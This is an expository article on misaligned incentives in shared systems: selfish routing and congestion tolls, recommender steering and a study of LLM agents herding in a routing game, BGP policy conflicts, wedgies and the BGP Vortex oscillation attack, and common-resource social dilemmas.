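The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A large number of drivers travel between the same two towns. One road always takes 1 hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. The global objective is a cost here, the total travel time:

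C(x) = x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x².

The variable road never takes longer than an hour, so no driver can do better on the other one. Everyone takes it, and the total is 1. At the optimum, x is 1/2, so half the drivers take 30 minutes and half take an hour. The total is then 3/4, which makes the price of anarchy 4/3.

Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* that 4/3 is the worst ratio for any network whose delays are linear in traffic. If delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, as in a formula that traffic engineers often use, it is about 2.15. But in simulations of eight real road networks, they find ratios of only 1.01 to 1.09 at normal demand, and at most 1.20 when demand shifts.

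Selfish routing is a potential game, so drivers who keep switching to faster roads eventually settle. For Pigou's roads the potential is x²/2 + (1 − x), where x is the fraction of drivers on the variable road, and it falls with every such switch. The potential is 0.625 at the optimum and 0.5 when everyone is on the variable road, so switching leads drivers away from the optimum.

The drivers' utilities are misaligned because each driver ignores the delay it causes others. An extra driver on the variable road spends x hours there and adds x hours to everyone else's trips combined, so total travel time rises by 2x. A marginal-cost toll charges drivers for the delay they cause others. In general the toll is x × ℓ'(x), where ℓ(x) is the road's delay and ℓ'(x) is its slope. Here it is x on the variable road and nothing on the other. If drivers count a unit of money as equal to a unit of time,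 they compare 2x on the variable road with 1 on the other and split evenly. Each road's toll depends only on that road's traffic, so the planner doesn't need to know the rest of the network.

### One toll, different drivers

Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, write a driver's cost as delay + s × toll. The sensitivity s is high for drivers who care a lot about money and low for those who care mainly about time. Suppose all drivers have the same s. On Pigou's roads they settle where x + sx = 1, so the share on the variable road is 1/(1 + s) and

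total travel time = 1 − s/(1 + s)².

The total is 0.75 at s = 1. It rises to about 0.78 at s = 1/2, where too many drivers stay on the variable road, and to about 0.81 at s = 3, where too few do. A planner who knew s could always reach the optimum by dividing the toll by s.

A planner who knows only a range for s can still keep total travel time low by charging much more. Suppose the toll on each road is κ × [ℓ(x) + xℓ'(x)], which is 2κx on the variable road and κ on the constant one. Drivers then settle where x = (1 + sκ)/(1 + 2sκ), which approaches 1/2 for every s as κ grows. With κ = 10, the total is 0.754 for s = 1/3 and 0.750 for s = 3. This works because tolls this large far outweigh travel time in drivers' choices, and they are proportional to each driver's marginal contribution to the total. But every driver pays about ten times the value that a driver with s = 1 places on an hour,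 and the model assumes that nobody stays at home to avoid the toll.

### Why a local toll that helps must sometimes harm

On Pigou's roads, the ordinary marginal-cost toll lowers total delay at every positive s, even when it doesn't minimize it. Brown and Marden ask whether any toll can be this safe on all networks. They consider tolls that, like the marginal-cost toll, depend only on a road's own delay function and traffic. They measure safety by the perversity index, the worst ratio of total delay with the toll to total delay without it, which is 1 for a toll that never does harm.

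They prove that if drivers' sensitivities are diverse and unknown, any local toll that lowers the price of anarchy over all networks has an index above 1. They first find every toll that might be safe by testing tolls on small networks where drivers already route themselves optimally, since a safe toll must not change drivers' choices there.

1. One route consists of two roads in a row, with delays ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and a rival route consists of one road with delay ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. Drivers should split evenly, so the toll on the single road must equal the sum of the other two tolls.
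2. Between two roads with constant delays, drivers should take the faster one, however busy it is. This forces the toll on a constant road to be a fixed multiple, κ₁, of its delay.
3. If the delays on two parallel roads are proportional to the same power of traffic, x^d, drivers already split optimally. To preserve the split, the tolls must also be proportional to x^d.
4. When traffic is light, everyone should use such a road in preference to a slower constant one. The toll must therefore be low enough not to drive away even the most sensitive driver.
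5. Any other delay function can be paired with a power function that has the same delay and the same marginal cost at a given flow, which extends the result to all roads.

The only tolls that pass these tests have the form

toll = κ₁ℓ(x) + κ₂xℓ'(x), with 0 ≤ κ₂ ≤ κ₁ + 1/S,

where S is the highest sensitivity. If κ₂ = 0, the toll is proportional to delay. It multiplies all of a driver's costs by the same factor and changes nobody's route, so it cannot help. That leaves tolls with κ₂ above 0, and for each of these Brown and Marden construct a network where it does harm.

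The network builds on Braess's paradox, in which a free shortcut makes everyone's trip longer. For the ordinary marginal-cost toll (κ₁ = 0, κ₂ = 1), it has two roads whose delays equal the traffic on them, p and q, and four routes:

| Route | Delay |
|---|---|
| Upper | p + 1.125 |
| Lower | 1.125 + q |
| Shortcut | p + q |
| Bypass | 3 |

There are two units of traffic, one with s = 1 and one with s = 1/8. Without a toll, 0.25 units take the shortcut and 0.875 take each of the upper and lower routes. Every trip takes 2.25, so the total travel time is 4.5.

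With the toll, all the less sensitive drivers take the shortcut, so p = q = 1 and their trips take 2. A driver with s = 1 would face a cost of 1 + 1 + 1.125 = 3.125 on the upper or lower route and 4 on the shortcut, so takes the bypass at 3. The total rises to 5. The toll moves the sensitive drivers off the congested roads, as it should, but the others fill the space by using both of those roads on each trip. If all drivers had s = 1, the same toll would lower the total to 4.24, the optimum.

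The theorem requires that some drivers may be almost indifferent to money. If the planner knows a positive lower limit on s, very high tolls can bring every network close to its optimum, and the possible harm becomes small too. Tolls of limited size, however, can do harm even when all drivers have the same s. Brown and Marden show that if this shared s is unknown, the tolls with the best price of anarchy have a perversity index equal to that price of anarchy, so the networks where such a toll performs worst would be better off without it.

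### Parallel roads

If the routes have no roads in common, drivers cannot respond to a toll by taking a shortcut through two congested roads. Brown and Marden prove that every toll of the form above is safe on such parallel networks. With κ₁ = 0, the condition is κ₂ ≤ 1/S, so the planner sets the toll for the most sensitive driver and accepts that others will respond too little.

Exceeding that limit can do harm even on Pigou's two roads. Suppose there are only 0.4 units of traffic, as there might be late in the evening. The total is lowest, at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, when all of the traffic takes the variable road, which it does without a toll. With a toll of x and s = 3, drivers leave that road until x = 0.25, and the total rises to 0.0625 + 0.15 = 0.2125. With a toll of x/3, all of them would have stayed on the variable road.

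This caution weakens the guarantee at busy times. Suppose sensitivities lie between 1/3 and 3 and delays are linear. The safe toll, with κ₂ = 1/3 and κ₁ = 0, guarantees a price of anarchy of about 1.25 on parallel roads, compared with 1.33 without a toll. Raising the coefficients to κ₂ = 1 and κ₁ = 2/3 keeps the toll safe and improves the guarantee to 1.15, but drivers pay more. The ordinary marginal-cost toll guarantees 1.08 if drivers would use every road without it, which is not the case on the quiet evening.

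### Charging drivers or paying them

A planner could also pay drivers to take the less congested road. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) compares such subsidies with tolls. If all drivers respond identically and predictably, multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decisions. With the marginal-cost toll, a driver on Pigou's roads compares 2x with 1. The planner can halve both costs, to x and 1/2, by removing the toll and paying 1/2 to anyone who takes the constant road.

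The payment is half of that road's delay, whereas the toll at full traffic equals the variable road's whole delay. Ferguson and colleagues prove more generally that if every toll or payment is limited to the same fraction of a road's delay, the best subsidy is at least as good as the best toll. With linear delays, subsidies can guarantee the optimum with a limit of one half, while tolls need a limit of 1. At a limit of one quarter, the price of anarchy is 1.13 with the best local subsidy and 1.16 with the best local toll. A discount is more effective because it changes relative costs more. Lowering a road's cost by a quarter makes the alternative 33 per cent more expensive by comparison, while adding a quarter to a road's cost raises it by only 25 per cent.

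But subsidies depend more on knowing s. Under the payment of 1/2, drivers settle where x = 1 − s/2, or all take the constant road if s is 2 or more. Total travel time on Pigou's roads is then:

| Sensitivity s | Toll of x | Payment of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 1/2 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

At s = 2, the payment empties the variable road and wastes all the money the planner spent. The toll corrects itself because it falls as drivers leave the road.

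Larger tolls make differences between drivers matter less, as κ = 10 did above. Ferguson and colleagues prove that no local subsidy of any size can match this once sensitivities vary. For parallel roads that are all in use and have linear delays, with sensitivities between 1/S and S, they also find that subsidies have the better guarantee when the limit is below 1/S of the delay, and tolls do when it is above. With S = 3, the two are equal at a limit of one third, where both have a guarantee of 1.21.

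### Demand and the evidence from real charges

The planner may also not know how many people will drive. A toll that varies with traffic adjusts automatically, but many real tolls are fixed in advance for an expected level of demand. Paul and colleagues try to make fixed tolls more robust by adding a surcharge to roads that join well-connected junctions but have few short detours. When demand shifts, the surcharge brings traffic on bottlenecks up to 29 per cent closer to its optimal level, but it changes the worst-case total cost by less than 0.25 per cent, so it mainly protects particular roads.

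In all these models the number of trips is fixed, so a toll can help only by changing routes. Real charges, such as the one New York has had in part of Manhattan since January 2025, can also lead people to travel at another time, take the train or stay at home. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, summarise reviews that find the benefits of road pricing exceed its costs. They attribute most of its success to lower demand, which depends heavily on good public transport, and say it is hard to tell whether pricing reduces the price of anarchy.

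Faster traffic after a charge is therefore weak evidence about route choice. If a tenth of the drivers on Pigou's roads stopped travelling, the rest would arrive 10 per cent sooner, even though they would all still be on the variable road. To separate changes of route from reduced travel, an evaluation would have to follow the routes of people who kept making the same trip. It would also have to consider who changed their behaviour, since a charge affects wealthy drivers less.

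### Steering with recommendations

Navigation apps can influence routes without charging anyone, if drivers will accept a route slightly slower than the fastest. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) show the effect of this tolerance using ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. Selfish drivers take the variable road in every copy, and each trip takes 10 hours. An app could instead assign each tenth of the drivers to the constant road in a different copy and the variable road in the other nine. Every variable road then carries 0.9 of the traffic, and each trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who ignored the app could finish in 9 hours, so the assigned route is about 1 per cent slower than the fastest available, but 9 per cent shorter than the original 10-hour trip.

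For linear delays and a small tolerance ε, measured as a fraction of the fastest time, the largest possible saving is about √ε. A tolerance of 1 per cent could therefore save up to about 10 per cent. It could also add about that much, so drivers' willingness to follow an app helps only if the app chooses their routes well.

Competing apps may not do so. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) studies several planners, each with a fixed group of users. Each planner minimises its own group's travel time, and users follow its advice unless they expect to save more than a set amount of time by ignoring it. The planners share a Braess network with one unit of traffic and the upper, lower and shortcut routes described earlier, but with 0.75 in place of 1.125 and no bypass. Total travel time is 1.25 at the optimum, where nobody uses the shortcut, and 1.5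 when drivers choose selfishly.

If users are willing to give up enough time, two planners of equal size reach the optimum. Four planners stay 5.6 per cent above it and eight stay 11.1 per cent above it, even when users follow any advice, because each planner counts the delay its users cause one another but ignores the delay they cause other planners' users. An extra driver on a congested road with traffic p adds 2p to total travel time, but with K planners of equal size, the driver's planner counts only p + p/K. The planners keep using the shortcut until this counted time reaches 0.75, at p = 0.75K/(K + 1). Traffic is then 0.5 for two planners, 0.6 for four and 0.67 for eight, and it approaches the selfish level of 0.75 as the number of planners grows.

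These results cover one small network with planners who interact only once. Wang and Anastasopoulos cite work by Ivan Geffner and colleagues in which planners that interact repeatedly can sustain efficient traffic by responding to one another's deviations. The same conflict arises whenever an intermediary is responsible only for its own side, as with internet networks that route their own customers' traffic or AI agents that share a budget or a calendar.

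Carissimo and colleagues consider a single recommender whose users are learning algorithms. Between 100 and 900 agents repeatedly choose routes on a Braess network, where the travel time is 2 if everyone is selfish and 1.5 at the optimum. Before every trip, the recommender shows each agent a signal. The agents use Q-learning, so each one keeps an estimate of how good each route is after each signal and usually picks the route with the highest estimate. The recommender can read these estimates. If an agent's estimates favor the shortcut after one signal and the upper route after another, the recommender can show it the second signal to steer it toward the upper route.

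With three signals, the agents did about as well as with no recommendations. With 93, average travel time came very close to the optimum. Random signals did worst. The signals carry no information about traffic, so a fully rational driver would ignore them. They work by making the shortcut seem worse to the agents than it is. The method also needs a recommender that knows every agent's estimates, which Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Such a recommender could just as easily steer traffic towards its own goal.

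### Fifty agents and one warning

Language models read the meaning of a recommendation and may try to predict how others will react to it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested what happens when many copies of one model do this. Fifty agents chose between two identical roads on each of 60 days. A road with n agents on it took 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. It knew the rules and its own last five trips, and its instructions asked it to consider how others might react to the same information. The experimenters ran each of four daily messages ten times:

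| Daily message | Mean trip, minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

With no message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day and kept ending up in the same traffic jam. With the warning, about 96 per cent stayed on one road while the other was almost empty. None of the ten groups escaped when the experimenters extended the runs to 100 days.

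This was not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving more than an hour. But on Pigou's roads, no driver can gain by switching, and the loss comes entirely from the drivers' preferences.

The agents' stated goal was aligned by the test used for the other cases. On two identical roads with linear delays, switching shortens an agent's own trip exactly when it lowers total travel time, so telling each agent to minimise the total would not have changed its best response. The agents failed because, given the same warning, each expected the others to move to the empty road. As a result, none of them moved, and the prediction was wrong every day. In a sample of 2,750 explanations the agents gave under the warning, 89 per cent mentioned other drivers switching or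 crowding a road, although such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, the mean trip took 71 minutes when all the agents saw yesterday's travel times, 65 when 5 of them saw the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. About 70 per cent of the agents that saw travel times chose the less crowded road, but only about 4 per cent of the warned agents did, so a mixture of the two groups comes closer to an even split.

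The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither locked onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini also avoided locking onto one road when allowed to reason before answering, and its mean trips were 70 to 75 minutes. Reasoning did not always prevent this, however. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road even when it saw only the tip, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

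People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants in groups of 20, and their trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently followed the warning and others consistently went against it. Such differences between drivers make tolls hard to set, but here they may have kept the roads balanced.

In a further 24 groups, people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone saw the tip and the warning:

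| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's mean trip | Agents' mean trip | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, the people chose it 91 per cent of the time, which brought the roads about as close to balance as the agents' choices allowed. In those groups, a commuter who let an agent choose would have spent almost twice as long on the road as one who chose for themselves.

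## Internet networks that each set their own routing policy

The internet joined about 75,000 independently run networks in 2023, according to *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023). Telephone companies, universities and cloud firms own these networks, and nobody has the power to charge them all, as a road planner can charge every driver a toll. The networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which lets each of them rank routes as it likes.

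### How a network picks a route

A network announces its own addresses to its neighbours. A neighbour that chooses to use the route adds its own number to the list of networks on the path and may pass the announcement on. Networks further away often hear of several routes to the same addresses, and each of their routers picks one. According to *A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies* by Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, the router first compares local preference, a number that the network's operator sets. If two routes tie, it takes the one that crosses fewer networks. Other criteria, such as the nearest exit and the oldest route, break any remaining ties.

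Local preference mostly follows contracts. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their own customers free of charge. A network therefore earns money on traffic it sends through a customer and pays for traffic it sends through a provider. One operator told Gill and colleagues that customer routes come first "because they pay us". So a network may choose a path that starts with a customer and crosses five networks instead of a direct link to a peer.

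In a common-interest design, every network would rank routes by one global objective, such as the total delay of all traffic. But separate companies own the networks, and no authority can tell them what to prefer. The rankings also reveal business secrets, which non-disclosure agreements often protect. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, consider a milder remedy, in which a central registry would check all the networks' rankings for conflicts. They expect some operators to refuse to take part or to let their entries go out of date. The check is also computationally hard, and rankings that pass it could still conflict after a link fails.

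### An equilibrium of paths

*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) presents a simplified model of BGP. One network is the destination, and every other network ranks the paths it will accept to that destination. A network can use a path only if the next network along is currently using the rest of that path. A solution to the stable paths problem gives every network the best path available to it while the others keep theirs. This is a pure Nash equilibrium, with each network's ranking as its utility. The solution is only a set of mutually consistent local optima, unlike the global optimum that a shortest-path protocol computes.

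Sometimes no such set exists. Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin (1996), in *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing*, showed that some rankings keep BGP switching forever, contrary to what most people then believed. Three networks are enough. Suppose that networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to 0, but network 1 would rather go through 3, network 2 through 1, and network 3 through 2. Each ranks its direct link second and any longer path last. The table follows the traffic through one round, with one network switching at a time:

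| From network 1 | From network 2 | From network 3 | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→3→0 | 2→0 | 3→0 | 3 goes through 2 |
| 1→3→2→0 | 2→0 | 3→2→0 | 1 returns to its direct link |
| 1→0 | 2→0 | 3→2→0 | 2 goes through 1 |
| 1→0 | 2→1→0 | 3→2→1→0 | 3 returns to its direct link |
| 1→0 | 2→1→0 | 3→0 | 1 goes through 3 |
| 1→3→0 | 2→1→3→0 | 3→0 | 2 returns to its direct link |

The last switch leads back to the first row. A network gets its favourite path only while the neighbour it relies on uses a direct link. A stable outcome would therefore require direct and indirect paths to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

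The six rows form a sink equilibrium. If a randomly chosen network updates at each step, all six occur equally often. Each network then has its favourite path a third of the time, its direct link half of the time and the long detour a sixth of the time. If the global objective were to cross as few links as possible, the best outcome would be for all three networks to use their direct links, crossing 3 in total, compared with an average of 5 on the cycle. The switching usually does more harm than the detours, because every switch triggers new announcements to other networks, and traffic can get lost while routers update their routes.

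### Two stable outcomes, and one that is hard to reach

When two networks each prefer to route through the other over using their own direct links, there are two stable outcomes: network 1 uses its direct link and network 2 routes through network 1, or the reverse. Which one they reach depends on whose announcement arrives first. Gao and Rexford point out that they may reach neither if they always update at the same time. Both start with their direct links, switch to the path through the other, find that this path has gone, and switch back.

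Griffin and colleagues also describe a case with a single stable outcome that BGP may fail to reach. They place a network 4 between networks 3 and 2 in the ring above, so that 3's preferred path becomes 3→4→2→0. Network 4 has no direct link to 0 and can go through either 2 or 3. If it prefers 2, there is no stable outcome, as before. If it prefers 3, there is exactly one, in which networks 2 and 3 use their direct links while 1 and 4 go through 3. But whenever 4 receives news of 2's direct path before news of 3's, it takes the path through 2 and advertises it to 3. Network 3 then switches to that path, and the cycle of switching starts again. With unlucky timing, this can go on for any length of time.

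The version with no stable outcome becomes stable if network 4 gets a direct link that it prefers to all other routes. Network 4 then never advertises the path through network 2 to network 3, and the four networks settle on fixed routes. If that link fails, there is again no stable outcome. The networks that start switching routes may be far from the failed link, and none of them has changed its policy.

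### Dispute wheels

In all these cases, the rankings form what Griffin and colleagues call a dispute wheel, a ring of networks that each have a path to the destination, called a spoke. Each network ranks the path along the rim to the next network and then down that network's spoke at least as highly as its own spoke. In the three-network conflict, the direct links are the spokes.

If the rankings contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable outcome, and BGP always reaches it. To see why an outcome exists, start from the destination and fix the networks' choices one at a time:

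1. Look for a network whose best remaining path leads straight into the part already fixed. Nothing can take that path away, so fix it.
2. If there is no such network, every network next to the fixed part prefers a path through others that are not yet fixed.
3. Follow one of these preferred paths to the last unfixed network on it. That network is also next to the fixed part, so it too prefers a path through others. Follow that path in the same way.
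4. There are finitely many networks, so this eventually returns to one already visited. The networks on the loop form a dispute wheel.

Without a wheel, the procedure never gets stuck and ends with a path for every network that can have one. There is also only one stable outcome, because tracing the places where two stable outcomes differ would reveal a wheel. The networks eventually stop switching paths, because following any that switched forever would also reveal a wheel. These guarantees still hold when links fail, because removing links only removes paths and cannot create a wheel.

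Ranking paths by a shared measure of cost is one way to rule out wheels. Suppose every link has a positive cost on which all networks agree, and no network prefers a dearer path to a cheaper one. In a wheel, each network i would then have

cost of rim section i + cost of spoke i+1 ≤ cost of spoke i.

Adding these up around the ring cancels the spokes and leaves the rim with a total cost of zero or less, which is impossible. But networks can settle on stable routes without agreeing on costs. Griffin and colleagues give an example that has no wheel, even though its rankings fit no set of positive link costs.

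A wheel does not always prevent a stable outcome. The four networks above settle while network 4 has its direct link, although their rankings contain a wheel. Finding a wheel is therefore not enough to rule out a stable outcome, and Griffin and colleagues prove that testing directly for one is NP-complete. A proposed outcome is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Their proof translates logic puzzles into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of networks with two stable outcomes. Each condition of the puzzle becomes a copy of the conflict with no stable outcome, plus an escape path that is available only if the variables satisfy the condition. The whole system can settle only if the puzzle has a solution.

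### A backup link that stays in use

Even when every network has settled on its routes, a customer may not get the routing it paid for. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005; RFC 4264) describes stable outcomes that nobody intended. In its first example, a company buys a main link from one provider and a backup link from another. The backup provider is a customer of a larger network, which is a peer of the main provider. The company asks the backup provider to use the backup link only if there is no other route.

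1. At first all is well. The main provider announces its route to the larger network, which passes it on to the backup provider. Traffic from all three reaches the company over the main link.
2. The main link fails. The backup provider turns to the backup link and announces it to the larger network, which tells the main provider. All traffic now uses the backup, as intended.
3. The main link returns, and the main provider announces it again. But the larger network already has a route through the backup provider, which is its paying customer, and prefers that to a route through a peer. It keeps the route it has and announces nothing new, so the backup provider never learns of an alternative to the backup link.

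Traffic from the backup provider and the larger network then stays on the backup link indefinitely. Like the pair described earlier, each of these networks prefers to go through the other. To restore the intended routes, the company has to shut down the backup link while it is carrying traffic. With two backup providers, it may have to shut down both backup links at once. If it shuts down only the one in use, the traffic moves to the other, which an operator would have had little reason to suspect because it was carrying nothing.

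The company notices traffic arriving on the wrong link, but the preference that keeps it there was set by a network it has no contract with. To the larger network's operator, the route looks like any other customer route. Griffin and Huston conclude that there may be no single operator with enough information to find the cause or work out the steps to fix it.

An operator who had all the configurations could search for such traps in advance. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations*, prove that any network with several stable outcomes has a set of critical links that can move it from one outcome to another if they fail and then recover. Their method simulates the network, disconnects and reconnects each link in turn, and checks whether the original routes return, so the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of links.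 In the example above, testing the main link exposes the problem.

If the routes change, the network must have more than one stable outcome. Unchanged routes show that the network is safe only if a single link is enough to move it from one stable outcome to another. Yang and colleagues observe that one link is usually enough, but they leave the general case open. They have built a prototype on Batfish, which simulates networks from their configuration files. Companies keep those files private, so the method suits one organisation's networks better than the whole internet.

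The search also covers a second source of multiple outcomes, the rule that breaks ties in favour of the oldest route. When a link fails and recovers, its route becomes the newest and loses ties it used to win. About three quarters of the operators who answered Gill and colleagues' question about this rule had it switched on. Some believed it makes routing more stable. It does discourage needless switching, but it also makes the outcome depend on past failures.

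### Stability without a shared objective

Gao and Rexford found conditions under which the networks settle even though each pursues its own interest:

- **Preference:** every network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers or providers.
- **Export:** a network announces routes that it learned from peers or providers only to its customers.
- **Hierarchy:** no network is, directly or through a chain of others, its own provider.

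A profit-seeking network would mostly do the first two anyway, since its customers pay for traffic and it doesn't want to carry other networks' traffic for free. Within each class of neighbour, a network can rank routes however it likes and need not disclose the ranking.

The proof works through the hierarchy twice. On the way up, from customers to providers, each network that has customer routes chooses the one it prefers most. Its options are already fixed, because its customers with customer routes have made their final choices, and those with only peer or provider routes will not announce them upwards. On the way down, the remaining networks choose among routes from peers and providers. Their providers have already chosen, and their peers offer only customer routes, which were settled in the first pass. BGP reaches the same outcome whatever the order of updates, provided every network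 keeps updating. The conditions, and therefore the guarantee, still hold if links or whole networks fail.

One network that breaks the preference rule can be enough to undo this. In the three-network conflict, suppose the destination, 0, is a customer of all three networks, 3 is a customer of both 1 and 2, and 1 is a customer of 2. Networks 1 and 2 are then choosing between customers, which the rule allows. Only network 3 breaks the rule, by preferring its provider, 2, to its customer, 0. If it kept to its direct link, the switching would stop at the first row of the table.

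The backup provider in the wedgie also breaks the rule, but at its customer's request. It ranks the company's backup link, a customer route, below a route from its own provider.

Feamster, Balakrishnan and Rexford, in *Some Foundational Problems in Interdomain Routing*, consider the problem unsolved. No single network can check the hierarchy condition, because it depends on everyone's contracts. Some networks also have good business reasons to break the export rule, for instance by carrying traffic between two peers under a special agreement. The conditions guarantee that routes settle, but not that they serve the global objective, so the routes may be long or slow.

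In 2011, Gill and colleagues asked about 100 operators whether they followed the conditions. Of those that carry traffic for others, 68 per cent said they followed both the preference and export rules, and 87 per cent said they followed at least the preference rule. However, the question excluded customer routes marked as backups, which are the ones that cause wedgies. The internet has also become less hierarchical. Kastanakis and colleagues report that links between peers rose from 13 per cent of known links in 1998 to 69 per cent in 2023. They find that some networks give the same preference to neighbours of different kinds, and that the choice of path depends less on business relationships than it did 20 years earlier.

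### Do policy conflicts cause real instability?

Gao and Rexford wrote in 2001 that conflicting policies had not yet caused routes to diverge on the internet, and suggested that providers' ordinary business habits might explain this. A year later, Griffin and colleagues wrote more cautiously that researchers had observed considerable instability, but nobody knew whether conflicts between networks had caused any of it.

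Oscillation inside a single network was a known problem by then, and it has a different cause. A neighbour that connects to a network in several places can attach a number to each route to show which entrance it prefers, with lower numbers better. The numbers can be compared only between routes from the same neighbour. RFC 3345, a 2002 document from the internet standards body IETF, gives an example with three routes. Routes X and Z come from one neighbour, which prefers Z, and route Y comes from another. For the network's western router, X is nearest, then Y, then Z. So Z beats X on the neighbour's number, Y beats Z on distance, and X beats Y on distance.

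The western router starts with only X and Y. It picks X and announces it to the eastern router, which compares it with Z and announces Z. Z eliminates X in the west, so the western router switches to Y and announces it. The eastern router then switches to Y, which is nearer than Z, and withdraws Z. With Z gone, the western router returns to X, and the cycle starts again.

All these routers have the same owner and follow the same rules. The cycle arises because large networks send fewer messages by having some routers pass on only their best route, so no router sees all the options. In *Survey on IBGP persistent route oscillation problem*, McPherson (2002) replied to an operator whose routing table was changing about a thousand times a minute, and reported knowing of "more than a few" real cases. The operator of such a network can fix the problem alone, for example by redesigning how its routers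 share routes. Routers can also pass on several candidate routes, an approach RFC 7964 standardised in 2016. Neither remedy would help networks whose owners want incompatible things.

Constant route changes in public data are weak evidence of a conflict between networks because, as Griffin and colleagues note, a route that keeps changing looks the same whether the cause is a policy conflict or a faulty router. The ISP Column (2022) found far more instability among IPv6 routes, which use the newer form of internet address, than among IPv4 routes, although the two should run over similar connections. It suggested that part of this might be an oscillation that never converges, but did not identify the networks or policies responsible, which outsiders can rarely do.

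More recent work has measured how common the conditions for a conflict are. *BGP Vortex* (Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single customer can create the three-network conflict on purpose, using only legitimate announcements. The customer connects to three networks that are all peers of one another and asks each to rank its direct link below routes from peers, as a company does for a backup link. It also asks each network not to announce the link to one of the other two. Each network then learns a route to the customer from exactly one peer and prefers it to its own link, so all three keep switching between the two routes forever.

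Stöger and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 largest networks accept both kinds of request. Among these 21, they counted 340 trios in which the conflict is possible, or 30 per cent of all trios of mutual peers. More than 96 per cent of the internet's networks are direct or indirect customers of at least one network in such a trio, and would receive the resulting flood of announcements. *BGP Vortex* (Stöger, 2026) summarises a laboratory test in which one conflict delayed other route changes by up to 40 seconds and cut connections for about 37 seconds.

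Network operators who discussed the paper on a mailing list were less worried. In Martin Tonusoo's thread, *mitigations for the BGP vortex attack* (2025), Tom Beecher called the attack highly implausible in practice and said the test routers were far weaker than real ones. Beecher also wrote that similar oscillations had been going on almost constantly for years, none of them malicious. This is an experienced operator's impression, and it does not separate oscillations caused by policy conflicts from those with other causes.

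Tonusoo repeated part of the experiment and reproduced the oscillation, but its effect depended on the software of the router receiving the flood. With one program, other route changes still arrived within a few hundred milliseconds, while with another they took more than ten seconds. Tonusoo also looked at public route data for three large networks and found that routes carrying both requests were rare. The evidence shows that policy conflicts can make real router software oscillate and that many large networks would allow it, but none of these studies traces an oscillation on the live internet to such a conflict.

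Some defences only slow the switching. When Tonusoo made one router wait a second between announcements, the message rate fell from about 5,900 a second to 1,700, and other changes arrived within two seconds. But 90 per cent of the operators who answered a survey by Gill and colleagues had disabled the timer that imposes this wait, which also delays useful updates.

Other proposals would end the oscillation by changing BGP itself. Griffin and colleagues describe an extension that attaches to each path a record of the changes that led to it. A loop in the record shows that there is a conflict and which networks are involved, so routers can reject the path. In *Making BGP-4 More Efficient and Oscillation-Free*, Nickel, Rieger and colleagues implement a different variant that is free of oscillation in theory. As with a shared ranking, no authority can make every network adopt these changes.

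Stöger and colleagues propose a rule that each network could adopt alone. A network would honour a customer's request to lower a route's preference only if the route still ranked above those from peers and providers. This would restore the preference condition and prevent both their attack and the wedgie. But the company in the wedgie example wanted to keep its backup link idle by asking its provider to rank that link last, and the rule would prevent this.

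## Learning agents that harvest a common resource

When agents harvest a common resource, such as fish in a shared lake, whatever one agent takes now leaves less for everyone later. Each agent's utility U_i is its own harvest, while the global objective W is the total harvest of all agents over time. An agent that catches one more fish keeps all of it, but the stock then recovers more slowly, and all the agents share that loss.

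In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call a situation a social dilemma if it meets three conditions. The total reward is higher whenever an agent cooperates instead of defecting. An agent can earn more for itself by defecting, for some choices by the others. Every agent would rather have everyone cooperate than everyone defect. The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma follow from two rules: defecting adds 1 to a player's own reward, and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's reward.

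| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

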